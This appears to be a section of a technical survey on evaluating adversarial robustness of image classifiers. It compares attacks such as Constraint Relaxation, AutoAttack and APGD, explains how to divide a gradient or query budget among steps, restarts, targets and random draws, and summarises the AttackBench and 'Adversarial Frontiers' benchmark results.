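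A run can also escape a poor maximum by temporarily leaving the allowed region. Pan and colleagues' Constraint Relaxation attack first runs PGD to rank the wrong classes, then targets a few of the most likely ones for up to 150 steps each. It halves the step size α at the start of every 30-step stage. The bound is ε + α for the first ten steps of a stage and ε for the rest, except for one step at ε − α. With ε = 8/255, α is 4/255 in the first stage, so the bound starts at 12/255 and then returns to 8/255, with one step at 4/255. After every step, the attack tests a copy of the image clipped to the true bound, so all of its successes are valid.

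Pan and colleagues tested their attack on 105 RobustBench models. It lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, and on average needed about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. But the differences in accuracy were small, as the results for one CIFAR-10 network show.

| Attack | Accuracy | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
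| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| Its targeted APGD component alone | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| Constraint Relaxation | 67.55% | 104 | 62 |

AutoAttack makes many of its forward passes in Square Attack, which it includes for models on which gradient-based attacks fail. Comparing Constraint Relaxation with the targeted APGD component alone is therefore fairer, and Constraint Relaxation still used about a tenth as many backward passes as that component.

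Little of that saving seems to come from the relaxed bound. When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation and kept all other settings, accuracy on six leading models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, to within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figure. Much of the saving probably comes from choosing few targets and repeating the attack only on images that had come close to an error (a margin below 0.05). Limiting the repeats this way is risky on a jagged defence, where an image may seem far from an error in one run and be misclassified in the next. RobustBench excludes many such defences, so these tests would not have exposed the problem.

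### Dividing 1,000 gradients

For an attack that does not stop early, the number of gradient evaluations per image is

$$\text{steps}\times\text{restarts}\times\text{target classes}\times\text{random draws per step}$$

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 gradients for each image could divide them in any of these ways:

| Steps | Restarts | Targets | Draws per step | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
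| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the loss is still rising after several hundred steps |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | different runs break different images |
| 100 | 1 | 10 (one untargeted run and nine targeted) | 1 | targeted runs break images that untargeted runs miss |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 20 | gradients at the same image disagree |
| 25 | 2 | 4 | 5 | all four factors help, and 25 steps are enough |

With output-diversified starts, the second plan becomes ten runs of 98 PGD steps, each after two steps to find the start.

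The formula for restarts shows when a longer run is worth its cost. Let p(K) be the chance that a run of K steps breaks an image. Doubling the length halves the number of runs, so it pays only if

$$p(2K) > 1-\big(1-p(K)\big)^2$$

If a 100-step run breaks an image with probability 0.10, a 200-step run must do so with probability above 0.19 to be a better use of the same compute. With a budget of 1,000 steps, ten short runs break the image 65% of the time. Five long runs break it 56% of the time if each succeeds with probability 0.15, and 76% of the time if each succeeds with probability 0.25.

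A pilot on 50 to 100 images can supply these figures. The evaluator changes one factor at a time, keeps the total number of gradients equal, and counts how many images each plan breaks. The pilot should ideally use images that survived a short first attack, since every plan will break the easy ones. An attack's successes remain valid even if it was tuned on the test images, but an evaluator comparing two defences should tune the attack equally carefully for both.

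For defences with random outputs, published tests disagree on how many draws are worthwhile:

- *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found that averaging made the attack no stronger than ordinary PGD on its own defence.
- *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain beyond ten draws.
- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports a substantial gain from one draw to five and a marginal one from five to ten, for images that the attacker transferred to other models.
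- *DRIFT* (2025) found that going from ten draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at a bound of 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255.

The right number of draws therefore depends on the defence and the bound, and a pilot at a small bound may underestimate it. The *DRIFT* test also kept the number of steps fixed, so it does not show whether the extra draws used the computation better than extra steps would have.

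Restarts do not make up for ignoring a defence's randomness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its developers had used several restarts, but each step of their attack followed the gradient for a single random choice of pixels. Restarting does not correct that gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 random choices at each step.

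### AttackBench: comparing attacks at equal cost

Published comparisons of attacks often give the attacks different amounts of computation. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues set a common limit of 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so the limit allows 1,000 gradients. They tested 102 implementations, from six software libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. For PGD and other attacks that work within a fixed norm bound, they added a search over ten bounds and divided the queries among the bounds.

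For each image, they took the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances give the best known robustness–perturbation curve, which reaches zero at some bound $\varepsilon_0$. With $A$ for the area under an attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, $A^*$ for the area under the best curve and $\rho_0$ for accuracy on unaltered images, the attack's optimality is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

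The area is the average distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the best distances for five images are 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12, and an attack finds 1, 4, 3 and 9 but fails on the last image. The averages are 5 and 5.8, so the attack's optimality is (12 − 5.8)/(12 − 5), or 89%. The failure doesn't lower the score, because it counts as $\varepsilon_0$, which is 12, the same as the best distance for that image. If the last image's best distance were 100, the same attack would score 99%. One very robust image can therefore push all the scores towards 100%, and a small gap between scores may hide real differences at the bounds that matter.

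The table lists the leading attacks, with results averaged over the models for each dataset. PDPGD (primal–dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts how much weight it gives to causing an error as it runs.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 leader | CIFAR-10 runner-up | ImageNet leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for ℓ1, 90.9% | APGD for ℓ1 |
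| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

APGD did very well despite being designed for a fixed bound. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of those that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Few of them use momentum or Adam. Plain PGD was still among the five best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. APGD's ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from about 91% with the original code to about 26% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. The extra starts would strengthen an attack at a single bound, but here they used up queries at the larger bounds, and the search ended before it had tried smaller ones.

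On ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 36% and 96% in ℓ2. Cinà and colleagues note that the weaker one used the cross-entropy loss and the stronger one used the DLR loss. The choice of loss may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Some attack implementations contain coding errors. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any starting image is still classified correctly. One library's DeepFool fails on some class labels when it processes images in batches, and another's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during projection. Before a long test, an evaluator should therefore run the chosen code on a few images and check how many queries it makes.

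### "Adversarial Frontiers": dividing queries among several attacks

AttackBench scores each attack alone, but two strong attacks may find the same adversarial examples. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for dividing a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. Their pool has seven attacks, each of which can make one untargeted run and nine targeted runs. Most can also make five random restarts. A single run has at most 500 steps, or 1,000 queries.

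The method starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that raises average optimality most per extra query. A gain of 0.5 points from 100 queries is therefore preferred to a gain of 2 points from 1,000. The method continues until the ensemble reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and extend the same test later. Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

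The pool includes a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Because the bound changes during the attack, this version scales the step size with the bound and returns to the best adversarial example so far when it halves the step size.

The table shows how the largest ensembles spend their 12,000 queries.

| Norm | Attacks selected | First runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, PDPGD, FMN | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
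| ℓ1 | APGD with two losses, PDPGD, FMN | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA, PDGD, APGD with two losses | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with two losses, PDPGD, FMN | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

ALMA and PDGD are two more minimum-norm attacks that adjust a penalty as they run. DDN does not appear, although it led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking, because the method selects attacks only for what they add to those already chosen. At 4,000 queries, none of the ensembles includes a targeted run. Restarts already take between 37% and 60% of the queries, so they seem to be the more query-efficient way to improve a small ensemble, at least on these models.

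Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences, both over the whole curve and at the usual reference bound. They counted the defences on which each ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Reference bound, 4,000 queries | Reference bound, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
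| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The largest ensemble had its strongest result in ℓ2. At the reference bound, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack, and it cut one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained better by an average of 0.2 points at the reference bound, possibly because it makes nine targeted runs with the DLR loss, while the ℓ∞ ensemble makes almost none.

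The comparison over the whole curve slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack tests one bound at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten bounds and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Many of the differences in optimality are well below one percentage point, so this error could affect the comparison.

The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has broken it, so at one bound in ℓ∞ it used between 192 queries per image, on a model with no robustness, and 6,691, on a model with 67.8% robust accuracy. For the ensembles, the evaluator sets the query limit in advance, and they give the whole curve rather than a result at one bound.

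An optimality near 100% means only that an ensemble comes close to the best result of its own pool. If all the attacks in the pool fail for the same reason, the ensemble can match that result and still miss nearly every adversarial example. This would happen with the three-pixel classifier with rounded inputs, because every attack in the pool would get a gradient of zero. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks and does not faithfully test defences that mask gradients or include non-differentiable parts.

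A fixed ensemble is therefore no more adapted to a new defence than AutoAttack is. The evaluator must first repair the gradient, the loss and the success test in each attack. The published allocation may still fit poorly, because Scionis and colleagues chose it on models where one gradient per step was enough. If a defence needs 20 random draws per step, 12,000 queries allow only about 300 steps, and the evaluator has to decide again how to divide them.
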